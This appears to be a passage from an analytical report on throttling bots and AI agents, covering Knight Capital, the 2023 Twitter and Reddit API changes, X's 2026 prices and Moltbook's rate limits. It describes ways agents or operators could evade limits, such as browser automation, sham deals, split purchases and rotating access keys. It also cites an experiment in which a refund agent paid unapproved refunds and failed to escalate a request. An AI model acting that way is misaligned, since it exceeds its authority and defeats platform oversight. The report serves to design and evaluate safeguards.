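The range used to be 0.75 percent. For an option that last traded at 100 rupees, the exempt prices were 99.25 to 100.75 rupees and are now 60 to 140. For an option that last traded at 10 rupees, exempt prices could differ from that by only 0.075 rupees, but now they can be as high as 30. Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India's *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026) confirms that the penalties and the rules for shares and futures stay the same.

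This makes normal option trading easier, but if traders respond as they did in 2012, the ratio will do even less to reduce the number of messages.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a software fault at Knight Capital, a large American broker, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server ran an old function that split customers' orders into smaller ones but no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the original ones.

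Knight made about 1,500 trades a second across 154 stocks and several exchanges, or about ten a second per stock. A cap on each connection set high enough for a busy broker might never have taken effect.

A cap of 100 orders a second across the whole firm would have reduced Knight's loss. The fault would have produced at most 270,000 orders in 45 minutes. Assuming one trade per order and the actual average loss of $115 per trade, Knight would have lost about $31 million. This estimate is rough because the loss on each trade depends on how far the price moves. The cap could also have delayed ordinary customers' orders on a busy morning.

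An order-to-trade limit would not have helped Knight, because the trades themselves caused the damage. At a limit of 70 orders per trade, Knight's 4 million trades would have allowed it to send 280 million orders.

A software check comparing the shares traded with the shares customers had ordered would have worked much better, because it could have stopped each order once it was full. A limit on the value of shares Knight could buy or sell on its own account would have been a useful second barrier, because it wouldn't have relied on the faulty program's count.

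Slowing the orders would have helped only if someone had used the extra time well. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run the old function too.

### A ratio of requests to completed deals

A marketplace for agents could similarly limit how many requests an agent sends for each deal it completes. New agents have no deals yet, so they would need a starting allowance, as on Hyperliquid, the blockchain exchange:

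```
requests allowed = starting allowance + limit * completed deals
```

Such a rule would suppress probing by agents that don't trade. If the starting allowance were 100 requests, a competitor's agent that tried to copy a seller's price list with 5,000 requests, without buying anything, would have to stop after 100.

The rule would also end loops that produce nothing, however slow they are. At their estimated combined pace of one message every 43 minutes, Ash and Flux would have used up 100 messages each in about six days. In effect, the ratio gives each agent a fixed allowance of messages that only completed deals can renew. An agent stuck in a loop of purchases would keep renewing its allowance, as Knight would have, so the marketplace would also need a spending cap.

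The ratio would do the most harm to comparison shopping. A buyer's agent that sends five messages to each of 20 sellers and then buys from the best one makes 100 requests for one deal. To stay within a long-run limit of 70 requests per deal, it could contact only 14 sellers per purchase. An agent about to run out of requests might also accept a poor offer to earn more requests. The customers' agents in Magentic Marketplace already tended to take the first offer, and this limit would give them another reason to do so.

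If each seller kept its own ratio of messages to trades, sellers with high prices would receive many questions and make few sales, and they might block careful buyers who had done nothing wrong.

Exemptions like Oslo's could partly solve this. The marketplace could exempt an agent's first question to each seller and any offer that improves on its last one, but still count offers the agent withdraws before the other side can respond. One second is long enough for trading programs to respond, but an agent that takes ten seconds to compose a reply would need perhaps 30. Agents could exploit these exemptions, as traders did in India. For example, an agent could raise its offer one cent at a time to find the seller's lowest price. Requiring a minimum improvement would make that slower.

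Sham deals are harder to prevent. As on Hyperliquid, an operator could trade with itself and lose only the commission. Oslo ignored trades worth less than 500 kroner, and a marketplace could set a minimum as well. The cost of getting around the limit would then be

```
price per extra request = minimum deal * commission rate / limit
```

If the minimum deal is $10 and the commission is 1 percent, a sham deal costs 10 cents and earns 70 requests, or about 0.14 cents per request. Raising the minimum to $100 would raise the cost to 1.4 cents per request, but honest customers would then earn no requests from purchases under $100. Ignoring deals between accounts that belong to the same principal would work better, if the marketplace could identify those deals.

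Buyers could also split one purchase into many to earn more requests. Oslo counted an order as one executed order even if it led to several transactions, and a marketplace could likewise count all of a buyer's purchases from one seller in a day as a single deal. It would also have to wait until the refund period had passed before counting the deal. Otherwise, an agent could buy something, collect the 70 requests and send the item back.

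A limit on messages per completed trade works only if the platform can count a clear event, such as a payment. Agents that gather news or answer questions don't complete trades, and if a platform accepted their own reports of finished tasks instead, they could raise their allowance whenever they liked.

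## Restricting API access across a platform: Twitter and Reddit in 2023

In 2023 Twitter and Reddit ended free API access for many programs that relied on it. Their new prices and quotas applied to both helpful and harmful programs, so the two cases test whether a platform can govern its bots this way.

### Twitter's prices and reading caps

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following year. At the start of February 2023, the company announced that free API access would end in a week. Developers didn't yet know what the paid version would cost (BetaNews, *Twitter is ending free API access next week*, 2023). Musk's reason was that scammers could easily set up 100,000 bots because access required no payment or verification (Fox Business, *Elon Musk says Twitter's free API is 'being abused badly'*). He expected a fee of about $100 a month, combined with an identity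 check, to "clean things up greatly" (Paul, *Twitter’s latest bad idea will kill vital research and fun bot accounts*).

Within days, Musk partly backed down and promised free write-only access for bots with "good content" (Fortune, 2023). Twitter published its new plans in March. According to Social Media Today, the free plan allowed users to write 1,500 posts a month. The Basic plan cost $100 a month and allowed them to write 3,000 posts per user or 50,000 per app, and to read 10,000. Enterprise plans cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab.

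These plans were poorly suited to the problem Musk had complained about. Spammers mainly need to write, and 100,000 bots with a free plan each could still have written 150 million posts a month. The free plan removed read access, which researchers and bots that reply to mentions need.

On 1 July 2023 Musk also limited how many posts people could read on the site itself. The first caps were 6,000 posts a day for verified accounts, 600 for unverified ones and 300 for new unverified ones. DW's *Elon Musk applies temporary limits on reading Twitter posts* (2023) reports that Musk raised them within hours to 10,000, 1,000 and 500.

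Twitter said the caps were meant to stop bots from manipulating conversations and from copying posts to train AI models (Taylor, 2023, *Twitter’s CEO Linda Yaccarino finally speaks four days into the platform’s meltdown*). It said it gave no notice because bots could have changed their behaviour to avoid detection, and that the caps affected only a small percentage of users.

A person who spends five seconds on each post reads 600 in 50 minutes. A crawler with 100 unverified accounts could still read 100,000 posts a day under the raised cap.

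### Reddit's price per call

Volunteer moderators run Reddit's communities, which are called subreddits. In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) describes the terms that took effect on 1 July. A program that logged in could make 100 requests a minute for free, and other programs could make ten. Beyond that, Reddit charged $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Its chief executive said the main reason for charging was that companies had been training language models on Reddit's comments without paying.

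Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit on a phone, made about 7 billion requests a month:

```
7,000,000,000 / 1,000 * $0.24 = $1.68 million a month
$1.68 million * 12            = $20.2 million a year
```

This agrees with the developer's own estimate, reported by NBC Washington, of about $1.7 million a month and $20 million a year.

Apollo had about 900,000 daily users, so the bill came to roughly $22 per user per year. Waltenberger and colleagues put Reddit's average advertising income at $12.31 per daily user per year. Reddit was asking Apollo for nearly twice what it earned in advertising from an average user, although Apollo's users may well have been more active than average.

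The free quota was generous for small programs. At 100 requests a minute, a bot could make 4.3 million requests a month, which would have cost about $1,040 at the paid rate. Apollo needed about 162,000 requests a minute. The quota separated programs by how many requests they made, regardless of whether they were helpful or harmful.

### Who left and who stayed

Several Reddit apps closed, including Apollo, Boost, Reddit Is Fun and Sync, according to TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained*. Many moderators had used such apps for tools that the official app lacked. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) reports that almost 7,000 subreddits went private on 12 June in protest. Reddit replaced moderators of large subreddits who refused to reopen them, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024).

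Most of the apps' users stayed. Waltenberger and colleagues followed 9,125 people who had posted in the subreddits of six apps, and compared their activity in February to May 2023 with August to November. The number of them active on an average day fell by 22 percent, and their comments fell by 16 percent. Among those who had threatened to leave, daily activity fell by 45 percent. In the ten subreddits most popular with the apps' users, the total number of daily users barely changed.

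The researchers attribute the 22 percent fall to the shutdown, but the study had no comparison group, and some of these people would have left anyway. Before the shutdown, an average of about six of them made their last comment each day, or about 1,100 in six months. On 30 June, 331 did, and the shutdown is the obvious explanation for that jump. The study couldn't track people who only read.

Makers of well-known Twitter bots began saying goodbye before the company published its new plans. Indicator lists tools for investigating accounts, such as TweetBeaver, that had depended on free read access. None of these reports gives a count of the bots that closed.

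Researchers could not afford to replace most of the access they lost. The Basic plan allowed 10,000 posts a month, which Nieman Lab calculated was 0.3 percent of what researchers could previously collect for free in one day. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) puts the new price of a million posts a month at $5,000. *Social Bots* (2023) reports that studies of spammers and bots were among the projects cancelled or suspended. Losing these studies made it harder for outsiders to check whether Twitter's policy against harmful bots had reduced their number.

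Spam accounts persisted after the new plans. In April 2024, a year later, Quartz described a backlash against X for failing to stop large numbers of accounts that linked to pornography and fake products.

### What happened to the bots

*Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,389 bots that Reddit users had identified by replying "good bot" or "bad bot" to their posts. The number of active bots began to fall in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced its API price. The bots' submissions, which start new discussions, rose sharply just before 1 July 2023 and fell almost to zero immediately after. They partly recovered, then declined again in 2024 and 2025.

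The timing suggests that the new terms caused the sudden drop, but they can't explain the decline that had already begun. The total number of bot comments didn't fall if the count includes AutoModerator, Reddit's own moderation program. AutoModerator is now about ten times as active as all other bots combined. Some of independent bots' work has therefore moved to a program that Reddit controls, which may make moderation more consistent but also more vulnerable to a single fault.

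The study included only bots with at least ten votes from users. Hidden bots rarely get that many, so Sun and colleagues warn that their results don't show that automation fell overall.

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) looked for inauthentic accounts in samples of English-language Twitter posts from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. It searched for accounts that used identical strings of hashtags, repeatedly shared the same posts or were active at the same times. The accounts found by each measure posted about as much after Musk bought Twitter as before. A bot-detection program gave higher scores to accounts sampled after the purchase, which suggests that the number of bots may have risen.

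This is weak evidence about the API price, because the researchers compared the periods before and after the October 2022 purchase. Several months of their "after" period came before the new plans, and the study ended before the reading caps. They also lost API access during the project and had to cut their sample from 25 minutes of posts a day to five. They make no causal claim about any particular policy.

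These studies show that Reddit's declared bots reacted to the API change and that inauthentic activity on Twitter didn't fall sharply in the first few months. None of them isolates the effect of the prices or caps on harmful bots.

### Why hidden bots escape the price

A bot can use a social network without its API by controlling an ordinary web browser. A script opens the login page, types a password, fills in the text box and clicks the post button. To the platform, this looks like a visit from a person, and the bot's operator pays nothing for API access.

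Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Bot Policies*, tested whether eight platforms, including X and Reddit, would stop AI bots. Because platforms monitor their APIs and limit their use, the researchers opened accounts by hand and then had a script log in and publish text or pictures from OpenAI's models. They checked the posts regularly until the end of July 2024, and no platform stopped the bots.

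The test involved one harmless bot per platform, and the Reddit bot posted only in a private subreddit. A large spam campaign would be easier to notice, but the researchers estimated that opening a hundred such accounts would be trivial for an attacker.

An API fee therefore falls on the bots that have identified themselves. Suppose a platform has 100 declared bots and 100 hidden ones, and the fee drives away 60 of the declared ones. The total number of bots falls by 30 percent, but all the hidden bots remain, and their share rises from 50 to 71 percent. If some of the 60 return through a browser, the platform also loses the access key and payment details that let it identify them.

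Reading caps on the website and account fees both affect hidden bots, but they also apply to people. In October 2023 X began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post. If a phone check cost another ten cents, a spam account would cost $1.10. If it published 50 posts a day for ten days, each post would cost about a fifth of a cent. That would deter the spammer in the earlier example, whose messages were worth a tenth of a cent each.

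### The case for charging

Platforms have good reasons to charge heavy users. Slashdot's *Reddit on New Pricing Plan* quotes Bloomberg's report that Reddit spends millions and wants to be "fairly paid". The alternative apps didn't show Reddit's advertisements, so Reddit earned nothing when people used them. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that users who switched away from these apps brought in an extra $16 million to $18 million a year, assuming they were worth as much to advertisers as average users.

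Christian Selig, Apollo's developer, published part of a call with Reddit in which he treated the $20 million as an opportunity cost, the income Reddit gave up by letting the app exist. Opportunity cost can justify a much higher price than the cost of running servers can.

AI companies were more valuable customers. Reddit has sold data licences worth more than $200 million over three years, or about $67 million a year, more than three times Apollo's expected annual bill. It would have struggled to sell those licences while anyone could download the same comments for free.

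Reddit set a single price per request, which did not distinguish between AI companies that copy comments in bulk and apps that show them to readers. It could have charged for these uses differently, for example by requiring a licence for AI training and charging apps by their number of users.

### The terms in 2026

X now sells API access by the request. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, explains that developers previously had to choose between plans at $200 and $5,000 a month. X lists these prices:

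| Action through the API | Price |
|---|---|
| Reading a post | $0.005 |
| Writing a post | $0.015 |
| Writing a post when summoned by a user | $0.010 |
| Writing a post with a link | $0.200 |

A hobby bot that posts ten news headlines a day with links would cost $60 a month to run, whereas it could have run for free on the 2023 free plan. According to X's changelog, public-utility apps keep free access, while other recent users of the free plan received a single $10 voucher, enough for 50 posts with links.

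According to X, customers without an Enterprise plan can read at most 3 million posts a month. Reading that many would cost $15,000. A crawler with 100 unverified accounts could have read the same number in 30 days under the raised reading cap of July 2023. Phone checks for those accounts would have cost $10, at ten cents each.

The price gap is just as wide for writing posts. In May 2026 X cut the daily allowance of unverified accounts from 2,400 posts to 50 posts and 200 replies, according to Hypebeast's *X Just Capped Free Accounts at 50 Daily Posts and 200 Replies*. Someone who bought an account for ten cents and used a browser to publish 50 posts a day for ten days would pay 0.02 cents per post. A post with a link costs 20 cents through the API, which is 1,000 times as much.

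X tries to close this gap with rules. Bots that use its API must carry an "Automated" label, name their operator and link to an account that a person manages. X bans them from liking posts and requires advance approval for AI-generated replies. Anyone who automates the website instead of using the API risks permanent suspension. All these rules burden honest operators from the first day but affect hidden operators only if X catches them.

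PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that since 23 February 2026, a program can reply through the API only if the other author has mentioned its account or quoted its post. This rule blocks uninvited replies, but it may not stop two bots from replying to each other in a loop. If each bot mentions the other in every reply, each reply could count as an invitation to write the next. At one reply every ten seconds, their operators would pay a total of $86.40 a day.

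The payment system can also stop a loop. A customer can set a monthly spending limit, after which X blocks further requests. Customers can also have X top up their credit automatically, but at most once every five minutes and never from a zero balance. A loop that used up a top-up within five minutes would therefore stop until a person added money. The two bots above would take about seven hours to spend a $25 top-up, so their loop could continue until it reached the spending limit.

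X's tighter controls also catch people. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), very active users complained in May that X had wrongly flagged them as automated.

Reddit has published less about its current prices. According to *Reddit API Pricing 2026*, a guide from Data365, which sells social media data, developers need Reddit's approval and the only public rate is still $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Sun and colleagues report that Reddit has introduced stricter account rules in response to AI, and they cite a March 2026 news report that Reddit might ask some users to show their faces. Such a check would apply to hidden bots as well as declared ones, but it would reduce users' privacy, as any identity check does.

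### Exemptions, notice and the official interface

An operator planning similar restrictions should first list the programs its users depend on. It should give free access to moderation tools and emergency alerts, which it would otherwise have to replace itself, and to researchers who measure abuse. A small free quota like Reddit's lets most hobby bots keep running without anyone having to judge their purpose.

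A platform that grants exemptions needs some check on who qualifies. After third-party Reddit apps closed, a few users kept them working by opening an empty subreddit, which made them moderators and gave them access to moderators' API keys. Reddit could have required a subreddit to have some real activity before its moderators qualified.

How much notice a platform should give depends on the measure. Twitter's argument for secrecy makes sense for a short emergency cap meant to expose bots, but charging for access works even if it is announced in advance. A hobbyist may need weeks to rewrite a program or find the money to run it, whereas Radivojevic and colleagues needed only a few hours to set up their accounts. Short notice therefore harms the bots a platform wants to keep more than the ones it wants to remove.

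Twitter set its first deadline before it had published any prices, and Reddit's developers learned the price only about a month before it took effect. A better plan would be for the operator to announce the price at least three months ahead and send each developer a monthly sample bill in the meantime. Developers could use that time to reduce their requests, and the operator would find out which developers of useful programs couldn't pay.

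To keep compliant bots on the official API, an operator has to make it a better choice than the website, with low prices for ordinary use, higher quotas for labelled bots and website limits at least as strict as the API's. This is especially important for AI agents, since many can already control a browser. If an agent can post a link for free on the website but has to pay 20 cents through the API, even an honest owner has a reason to choose the website.

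## Measuring whether a limit worked

Twitter and Reddit applied their new terms to everyone at once, so researchers had no similar bots on the old terms to compare against. The operator of an agent platform can get better evidence by first testing a limit on a loop created on purpose, then tracking a few measures in live traffic.

### Starting a loop on purpose

The test needs a closed copy of the system, with test accounts, dummy versions of any paid tools and a total budget that ends every run. The operator starts a loop and logs every attempted message, including refused ones. Each entry should record the time, the access key, the principal, the message that triggered the attempt and the limiter's decision. Language models don't answer the same way each time, so the operator should run the test several times with the limit on and several times with it off.

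An operator can test whether the limit holds under heavy traffic by running a fast loop, in which each message triggers two more. With a burst size of 20 and a refill rate of one message a second, the limiter should never have accepted more than 20 + t messages after t seconds. The operator can also test a slow loop, such as two agents told to keep answering each other, which the limit may not catch. If the loop's traffic looks the same with and without the limit, the operator also needs a turn limit or a total budget.

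*AgentWall* (2026) describes a safety layer for agents on a person's own computer and reports a simple test of its rate limiter. The developers sent 35 commands within a minute against a limit of 30. The limiter allowed the first 30 and refused the last five, and a separate session log showed the same result. The test confirms that the limiter counts correctly. It doesn't show whether the limiter would stop a loop, because that depends on what the agent does after a refusal.

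Limiters are more likely to fail on harder cases, such as bursts just before and just after a quota reset, traffic split between two replicas of the gateway, or a new access key for the same principal. Messages that arrive at the same instant are also worth testing. A limiter that reads the count before updating it can accept all of them, because every check uses the same old count.

A test should also measure whether the agent did its job, because counting only breaches of the limit can miss other failures. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent whose role allowed refunds of up to $500 received a request for $1,200, which it should have passed on. When the refund tool had no limit of its own, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. When the platform enforced the $500 limit, no refund above it went through in 60 trials, but in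 nine of them the agent paid a smaller refund that the customer hadn't agreed to, and in three it didn't pass the request on properly.

### Five measures for live traffic

| Measure | When the limit works | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages refused | Low, with short peaks | Always zero, or high and steady |
| Gaps between a sender's accepted messages | None below the required minimum | Many below the minimum |
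| Traffic per principal | Within the principal's quota | The total grows while each account stays within its own quota |
| Time to detection | Minutes | Staff learn of a loop from a bill or a complaint |
| Honest senders refused | Few, and their retries succeed | Light users refused at busy times, unfinished tasks |

A high, steady share of refusals suggests a loop that is running at the cap. If the loop makes up all the traffic and nobody retries, the share also reveals the loop gain:

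```
R = 1 / (1 - share refused)
```

A steady 60 percent would mean that each accepted message triggers 2.5 more.

The overall share of messages refused doesn't show which agents are affected. Suppose 1,000 honest agents send 100 messages each, while a loop attempts 20,000 and has 10,000 of them refused. The share refused is 8.3 percent, and no honest agent loses a message. If the same 10,000 refusals fell evenly on the honest agents, the share would be the same, but each agent would lose a tenth of its messages. An operator should therefore count refused senders as well as refused messages. The operator can also run a few test agents on ordinary tasks all day to check whether honest work still gets finished.

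Gaps between messages are most useful for checking a limit that sets a minimum wait. If an account must wait 20 seconds between comments, a chart of its gaps should be empty below 20 seconds. A peak just above 20 would come from senders waiting for permission to continue. A token bucket allows short gaps within a burst, so the operator should compare the number of accepted messages with b + rt instead.

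To measure the time to detection, the operator can start a small, harmless loop on the live system without warning the staff on duty. Timing should continue until the loop stops, because an alert doesn't limit damage unless someone acts on it. A slow loop needs its own drill, since it may produce no refusals for anyone to notice.

### Six rule changes at Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, changed its rules repeatedly in its first weeks. It can limit agents by refusing requests at its server or by rewriting the instruction files that agents download and follow. One of these files is a checklist that agents fetch at every check-in.

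Zerhoudi and colleagues' data cover 40 days and 1.3 million posts. They compared 41 archived copies of the files and found six changes during that period. They then compared activity in the week before and the week after each change, although only four days of data followed the last one.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
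| 5 February | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with comments fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions down 88%, first-day posts down 5.6% |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Crypto posts there down 83% |
| 25 February | Arithmetic challenges for new posts, looser advice on following others | Posts up 160% |
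| About 1 March | Rewritten check-in instructions | Posts down 48% |

They concluded that hard constraints change agents' behaviour at once and that soft guidance does not. But they had no control group, and something else could explain much of the result for most of the changes.

A MuleRun guide dated 30 January lists the previous limit as 50 comments an hour, or up to 1,200 a day, so the new comment quota was far lower. It could still have left most agents unaffected, since new agents in early February averaged about 29 comments on their first day. The site had been open for only three days, so there wasn't a full week of earlier data for comparison, and a security breach soon took it offline for about two days. The number of accounts making more than 100 comments a day would have been a better measure than the average, because it should have dropped to zero if the limit worked.

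**More frequent check-ins.** Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents began posting faster than others could comment. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) points to a different reason that posts outpaced comments. Nearly 63 percent of posts in Moltbook's first two months were short coded commands, most of them claiming units of a crypto token. Only 8.2 percent of these commands got a comment, compared with 61.3 percent of ordinary posts. On 9 February, four days after check-ins became more frequent, the commands made up 96 percent of all posts.

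Suppose ordinary posts had kept attracting comments at the old rate of 90.1 percent. The overall rate would still have fallen to 32 percent if token posts made up about 71 percent of the total. The token craze could therefore account for most of the fall, though more frequent check-ins may have helped it spread. Comparing comment rates for ordinary posts alone would help separate the two explanations.

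The new rules allowed an agent three posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours. If "actions" means posts plus comments, as it does elsewhere in the study, the average number of comments per new agent fell from about 29 to 0.4, while the number of posts barely changed. A cap of 20 can lower the average that far only if a small number of agents had been making most of the comments.

The agents joining the site had also changed. The study counted 24,478 new agents in the week before the caps and 68,629 in the week after. In Ayan's data, 73,750 agents made their first post on 9 February alone, when nearly everything on the site was a token command. An agent that joins to claim tokens has to post but has no reason to comment, so an influx of these agents would produce the same pattern without any cap.

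The average of 3.57 first-day posts after the change is also higher than the cap of three. Either some agents exceeded the cap, or the researchers defined the first day differently from Moltbook. A later, undated copy of Moltbook's instructions allows new agents one post every two hours, which would fit the average. If Moltbook enforced a cap of three, there would be a cluster of agents with exactly three first-day posts and none with four.

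**The crypto filter.** Crypto posts in the main community fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. The community's total must therefore have dropped from about 59,400 posts a day to 11,700, and posts on other subjects must have fallen by about 79 percent. If crypto posts had fallen at the same rate, about 5,100 a day would have remained. The filter may therefore explain only about 900 of the nearly 20,000 crypto posts a day that disappeared.

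Daily posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 after Moltbook began asking agents to solve disguised arithmetic problems, such as finding a lobster's speed after it slows down. According to Moltbook's instructions, a post stays hidden until its author answers correctly. The share of posts that had passed the check fell from 60.3 to 27.6 percent, but their number rose from about 7,300 to about 8,700 a day. Visible posts may therefore have risen by only 19 percent, while posts still waiting for an answer rose sixfold.

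Zerhoudi and colleagues judge that the challenges failed, because the share of posts marked as spam nearly doubled. They don't report how much of that spam was still hidden. Posts from the week before the change already carried "verified" and "failed" labels, so some form of the check may have started earlier. The looser advice on following other agents came at the same time, so its effect can't be separated from that of the challenges.

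Posts fell from 33,868 a day to 17,616 after the rewritten checklist told agents not to post "just because it's been a while". Part of the fall may be the end of the surge in posting that followed the challenges, because the "before" week here covers nearly the same days as the "after" week for the challenges. Posting stayed 45 percent above its level before the challenges. The researchers also split the data at 5 March, the date of the archived copy, although they think the change came around 1 March, so agents may have been following the new file for several days of the "before" week.

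### Do hard limits work where guidance fails?

Zerhoudi and colleagues count the rewritten checklist among the hard constraints, but it was only text that an agent could have ignored. If the checklist did halve the number of posts, that is evidence that guidance can work. The comment limit was a numerical cap, and it had no visible effect.

The researchers distinguish general advice from an explicit step in the checklist. Moltbook's files had long included advice to upvote good contributions, with little result. After upvoting became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. But the new checklist also made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, and the share of discussions in which the original author took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 percent. Four days may have been too short to see a change.

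The refund experiment is stronger evidence for enforcement because the researchers ran the same request with and without a ceiling. Its conclusion is narrower than the Moltbook study's. An enforced limit can prevent the specific action it checks, even when agents ignore their instructions, but it doesn't make them behave well when they stay under the limit.

Moltbook could have tested its new-agent caps by applying them to a random half of new principals for a week. Both halves would have joined during the same token craze. Choosing by principal instead of by account would have kept each principal's agents in the same group. The groups would still have influenced each other, because when a cap stops one agent from commenting, other agents get fewer replies. Assigning whole communities at random, or turning the cap on and off on random days, would reduce that problem.

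Outsiders can run a similar test of written guidance with their own agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a study that varied the rules given to agents on Moltbook. Under one cautious set of rules, the agent was not to post if it was unsure whether a post was necessary, accurate and safe.

### Checking the limits against individual accounts

Zerhoudi and colleagues write that agents obey rate limits when Moltbook introduces them. Public records of individual accounts suggest that some agents did not, or that Moltbook did not enforce the limits on them.

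A public record can show that an account broke a limit but not that it obeyed one, because some messages may be missing. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* reports that Moltbook returns at most 100 comments per request, and that the 0.49 percent of posts with 100 or more comments hold about 62 percent of all comments. A collector can therefore miss much of a flood. Public records also leave out refused messages.

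*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) examined an agent called eudaemon_0, which made 6,224 comments between 29 January and 8 February, an average of about 566 a day. The agent often commented in quick succession, and 48 percent of the gaps between its comments were under five seconds. The closest pair of long comments arrived less than a thousandth of a second apart, but that was on 30 January, before the 20-second rule.

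The published limits on those dates would have allowed far fewer comments. Both the MuleRun guide and version 1.7.0 of Moltbook's instructions list the limit before the change as 50 comments an hour.

| Period | Published limit | Most comments allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January, from 17:05, to 30 January | 50 an hour | 1,550 |
| 31 January to 8 February | 100 a day | 900 |
| Total | | 2,450 |

Even if the old limit had lasted through 31 January, the total would be 3,550. The agent also had 2,985 gaps of under five seconds between comments, all of which should have come before the 20-second rule. But the hourly limit would have allowed at most 2,750 comments up to the end of 31 January, too few to produce that many gaps. Moltbook failed to enforce at least one of its published limits on this agent, unless its real limits were different.

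Another account broke the limit on posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) reports 6,384 posts from one account in the 15 days from 19 April to 3 May, or one every 3.4 minutes. Moltbook's limit of one post per 30 minutes would have allowed 720, and the looser limit in version 1.7.0, ten posts an hour, would have allowed 3,600. The 30-minute limit appears in the January guide and in the later copy of the instructions, though neither dates from those two weeks. ClawHub's *Moltbook Publisher*, stored in mid-May, still lists a 20-second wait between comments and a maximum of 50 comments a day, so Moltbook had apparently not abandoned its limits.

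Such accounts may be exceptions. In Cha and Kim's data, 99 percent of authors made no more than 714 posts, just under the 720 that the limit allows. This would fit a limit that held for nearly everyone, but it would also fit agents that posted at every half-hourly check-in, so it doesn't prove enforcement either. The busiest accounts still matter, because the top tenth of authors wrote 78 percent of the posts.

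Moltbook may have exempted some accounts. Its instructions let trusted agents skip the arithmetic challenge, although they mention no exemption from rate limits. Moltbook also counts requests per access key and lets owners create new keys, so owners might have reset their quotas that way. Or the limiter may have failed when many messages arrived at once.

Anyone with access to Moltbook's logs could distinguish these causes. An exempt account would have no refusals, however much it sent. An account that switched keys would get a fresh quota with each new key. If simultaneous messages were the problem, the log would show several accepted at the same instant, followed by refusals once the count was updated.
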